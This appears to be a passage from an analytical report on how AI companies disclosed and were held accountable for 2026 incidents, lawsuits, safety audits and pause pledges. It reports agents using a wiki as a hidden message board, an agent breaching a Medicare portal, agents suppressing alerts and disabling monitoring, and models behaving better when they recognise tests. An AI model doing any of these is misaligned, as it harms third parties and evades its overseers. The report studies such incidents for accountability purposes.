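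OpenAI was much less open about the German wiki. Its agents had used this little-visited programming site as a private message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. The independent researchers who uncovered the activity said it stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The company said nothing publicly until Reuters reported the story in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

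In a 5 September statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI described the wiki episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already made public. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised a framework within weeks. Press coverage almost certainly prompted the promise, because OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without promising a framework. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also reached 12 more websites.

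Officials may have known about the wiki before the public did. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. In the United States, two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer, and one of the two, Pat Ryan, said it refused to.

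### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It retrieved some non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "at this stage" nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

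Almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which the Australian government released on 23 November at a senator's request, show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old runs, and had recorded it by 12 August |
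| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | Australian officials investigated before Albanese told the public |

OpenAI finally reported the breach by email to an address where the public can send security tips. Services Australia didn't see the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days. So the delay was not all OpenAI's fault, but 29 days is a long time to leave a government unaware of a security flaw.

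The email went out five days after OpenAI's statement about the wiki, which suggests that the embarrassment made OpenAI send it sooner. But the company had said it was still notifying victims, and it may have been checking what the agent had done. No Australian official is known to have asked for the information, because none knew about the breach. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised, and that Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The breach has since strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

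OpenAI admitted its role within a day when the victim had already gone public, but waited weeks when the victims had not. Either publicity or severity could explain the difference, since the attack on Hugging Face was also by far the most serious of the three incidents. OpenAI says it treated that attack as an ordinary security emergency and the wiki incident as a research matter. A serious breach that the victim had missed would help separate the two explanations. The Medicare breach comes closest, and OpenAI disclosed it slowly.

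OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of its records that had started before the attorneys general wrote. According to Calcalistech, Reuters reported on about 31 July that the review had already found more incidents, though Reuters could not establish how many. Legal demands therefore did not start the review, but they may have affected how much OpenAI disclosed about the results.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A month later, California alleged that the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may not measure the same thing, since the 80 could include many brief lapses that harmed nobody, but if they do, OpenAI had published less than a quarter of the cases. Customers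 had no way of knowing about the larger number until the state published it.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, on 16 November. The suit relies on two older laws: the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Public nuisance law is well suited to third-party harm because the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI failed a customer.

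The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had got out, and misled the public with assurances about secure testing and constant oversight. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations.

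OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

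OpenAI has a point about other labs. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, most of the unauthorised actions came from an Anthropic model. But other labs' conduct doesn't excuse OpenAI's, and California may take further action. When it served the September subpoena, the state said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

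The charge of obstruction is harder to assess. Only about seven weeks passed between that subpoena and the suit, and companies often negotiate longer over a large request for documents. But a company that has already searched billions of runs should be able to produce a list of what it found. The state can use the lawsuit to settle the argument, since a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records it has no right to withhold.

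SB 53 is not on the complaint's title page, and the introduction doesn't invoke it. The introduction alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which sounds like a breach of SB 53's central duty, but it uses the allegation to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading. That argument may be safer, since SB 53 doesn't seem to cover the hacks themselves.

OpenAI made all the changes described here before California sued, so the suit can explain them only if the company expected it. Bonta wants a judge to order further changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem and that an order would be pointless. The state's best answer is OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, the safeguard on which it had relied most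 since July. OpenAI can also drop its voluntary measures whenever they become too expensive, but it would need a judge's permission to stop following a court order.

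## Audits of what companies promised and what they did

An AI company can drop a voluntary safety measure when it becomes too expensive, and reporters won't always notice. Auditors are more likely to notice because they check every company against a full list of promises. Their results suggest that companies mostly keep the promises that outsiders can check by reading a web page. But most audits score what companies publish, so companies also earn points simply for publishing.

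### The White House promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more companies signed later. Breaking the promises carried no legal penalty, so they come close to a test of how reputation affects companies' behaviour without law, although the companies had good reason to expect that laws might follow.

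In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had kept its promises. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76 percent of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.

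The scores also varied widely between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the company's main model can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made sound and images (eight companies whose models make them) | 84% |
| Pay outsiders who find faults | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |

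(The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent for model weights. That can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7 percent, so the average can't exceed 21 percent. The 17 percent comes from the abstract.)

Companies scored highest on the promise that also serves as advertising. Their low score on protecting model weights is harder to interpret, because a company may guard its weights well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Half of the companies scored zero on paying outsiders to report faults. These zeros are better evidence of what companies did, because outsiders have to know about a reward to respond to it. A company that has published no such scheme probably doesn't have one.

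The scoring was also generous in places. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Reputation may explain the gap, because reporters and officials watch the leading developers most closely. But some of the other companies mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights has little relevance to them.

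### Grades from outside experts

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C− on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI.

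These grades are informed opinions. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute has campaigned for slower AI development since 2023, and one of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation. Companies can decline to answer the survey, and only five of eight answered it for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

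The institute publishes advice on how each company could raise its grade "with relatively modest effort". For Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the advice begins with publishing a full safety framework. A company could do that in a month without making any model safer. Some of the other advice would be harder to follow. For example, the reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its internal safety advisers.

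OpenAI had the index's best score for risk assessment, thanks to its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Within weeks of the cut-off, its agents attacked Hugging Face during one of those tests. A reader who took the grade as a sign that OpenAI tested its models safely would have been mistaken. Still, a single incident can't discredit an index, and a company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong.

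*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only openness. It scores developers on 100 questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. The score fell partly because the researchers made the test harder with new questions and added several secretive companies. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to prepare a report.

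Its most useful finding is that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. That fits the lopsided survey result on announced and missing safeguards. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, were the most open. Their customers are more likely to ask for documents before signing a contract.

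### Testing the models instead

Auditors could test the models instead of relying on documents, but companies can exploit weak tests too. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues scored dozens of language models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high for many of the benchmarks, so a company can present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety. If the correlation is 0.8, for example, capability accounts for 64 percent of the variation in safety scores.

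Researchers have since designed tests that better separate honesty from accuracy. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, which measures what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. Larger models knew more but were not more honest, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

The harder problem now is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own safety assessment. A company that trained its models against well-known safety tests could raise their scores without changing how they behave elsewhere, and might not realise it.

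### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks when the evaluator METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Several did so in the two weeks before the deadline, so a public deadline can make companies produce a document. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI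 that runs on its devices.

Legal deadlines seem to have improved the companies' safety frameworks further. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Its reviewers still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

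Companies have been worse at keeping their agreement to hold back a dangerous model. The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Counting published frameworks would not reveal this, because all four companies still have one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

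On 15 April 2025, OpenAI added a condition that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause.

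OpenAI's reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a competitor's unguarded model already helps 100 criminals, most of whom would use either company's model, and an unguarded OpenAI model would help only ten more. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards and truthfully say that it had added little risk. But once both models are unguarded, the competitor can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would do little to reduce risk, because most of its criminal users would switch to OpenAI's model. Critics feared that the least careful lab would set the standard for everyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also pointed out that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose.

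On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train more dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The commitment had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, but the third version left it out. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

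Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors moved ahead would help nobody. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company replaced the pledge with duties that outsiders could check more easily, including regular reports on its models' risks.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks generally. They want Anthropic to restore the pledge. A fixed threshold is supposed to provide a single moment that sets off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he worried about danger rising gradually without any such moment.

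Whether the change made anyone less safe depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge once it became expensive. If not, the company only stopped making a promise it wouldn't have kept. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, one of them involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. The pause shows that the company was still willing to stop for a while, but not whether it would have accepted the much longer pause that the old pledge could have required.

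Neither company suffered much visible damage to its reputation. Later in April 2025, users' complaints made OpenAI withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered them. But the company kept the clause, which only described something that might never happen.

Anthropic's removal of its pledge did not stop Claude's surge in popularity during the Pentagon dispute. Even the specialists who objected barely lowered Anthropic's score, which was 2.67 in the institute's December 2025 index, before it removed the pledge, and 2.66 in the next edition. The editions differ somewhat in their indicators and reviewers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a serious penalty would have shown. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record.

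Anthropic lost standing among people who work on AI safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company during 2026, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Their main complaint, though, was about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, so not all of this criticism can be attributed to the missing pledge.

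### Anthropic's risk reports

The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in place of its pledge are a good candidate for a costly signal, because they include information that embarrasses the company. Anthropic had published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025, together with an outside review by METR.

In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters that related to chemical and biological weapons and that it hadn't noticed at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses, including training a model directly on misaligned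 behaviour and letting unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic published all this two months before it filed its prospectus, though a cautious lawyer might have advised against it.

A company with worse lapses could publish a report that left them out, so a report's value as a signal depends on whether someone checks it. METR checked Anthropic's in October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to its models' limited capabilities and less to its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

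METR read a fuller version of the document than the 186 pages available to the public. The withheld examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is unusually direct evidence on whether a company looks safer than it is. Even a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, although Anthropic had been more open than most of its competitors.

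Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they couldn't have found a problem that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic could also have stopped them from publishing or removed passages. It did neither, even though the assessment was harsh and the company was preparing to sell shares. That counts in its favour, although blocking a review by a well-known evaluator might have brought worse publicity than the review did.

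METR got much more access for two further assessments, which it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning.

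Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These are fair reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that it has gone easy on Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic planned changes in response, and by August it called that risk "low" rather than very low.

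METR's criticism therefore probably changed how Anthropic described its models. Safeguards that the company added because of a METR review are much harder to find, though they might well appear in the evidence that Anthropic removes.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next major model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use the time to make its models harder to steal and better aligned. The other recent pauses followed incidents. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

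Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters quickly estimated what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive.

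| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
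| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

A six-week delay gains only about two and a half days of extra time because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The two forecasts rely on the same group's modelling, so their broad agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also measure only the extra time. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks fixing a serious security hole, the delay could do far more good than two extra days would.

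Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to a driver who is lost in fog near the Grand Canyon and slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that in early November Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown in September.

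As a costly signal, the delay has the same weakness as Anthropic's early decision to hold back Claude. Only the company knows when it would otherwise have started training. It might have been waiting for chips or for a fix to an engineering problem. The transfer of staff is more convincing. Nolan reported that Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from model-building teams to work such as security and alignment, after moving dozens in earlier months. A company that invented such a move would need more than 100 people to keep quiet about it. The transfers also take people away from the work that most directly earns money, which a lab that cared only about speed would be reluctant to do.

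Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. This is very weak evidence that markets reward safety. The shares had been trading for only seven days, far too few for an event study. They had dipped below $83 the week before, so they had already recovered by about 10 percent before the announcement. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some experts doubted the rumours, but investors who believed them might have bought shares because the company's AI seemed so powerful.

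Even if investors did reward the delay, the reward would make it a worse signal, because a careless lab could seek the same 8 percent rise in its shares by announcing a six-week delay to a project that was already running late.

### Using promises in court

Weak promises can still become useful later, because officials and judges can hold a company to statements it wrote for the press. California's SB 53 turned safety frameworks from voluntary policies into legal duties. California and Florida quote OpenAI's reassurances about safety in their lawsuits against it. A promise can also outlast the government that asked for it. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the companies' promises to the White House, even though President Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the change of administration.

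Anthropic's stock market listing means that shareholders can now sue it too. If the company had secretly started training in November, investors who bought shares at $98.85 because of the delay could claim that it had deceived them. "At least six weeks" is specific enough for a court to test. Amodei's other statement, that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", would be much harder to use because American courts usually dismiss claims based on vague optimism. The delay is also a slightly better signal than it would have been a month earlier, because lying about it now carries the risk of a shareholder suit.

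Companies can respond by keeping their most ambitious promises out of the documents the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it removed its pledge from that policy, which it had already separated from its legal duties. A court might still treat a false statement in a voluntary policy as misleading, but it would have little basis to object if a company openly changed the policy.

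Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make precise promises suited to their own circumstances and commit to reporting what they have done, for example after six months. Few companies will do all of that voluntarily if their competitors don't. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to require much of what Anthropic now does by choice, including independent testing and giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have. Such a law would burden Anthropic less than most of its competitors, which is a reason for some suspicion. It would also answer part of Gyges's objection, because Anthropic could no longer end the evaluators' access when it disliked their findings. The evaluators would still need enough staff to use that access.
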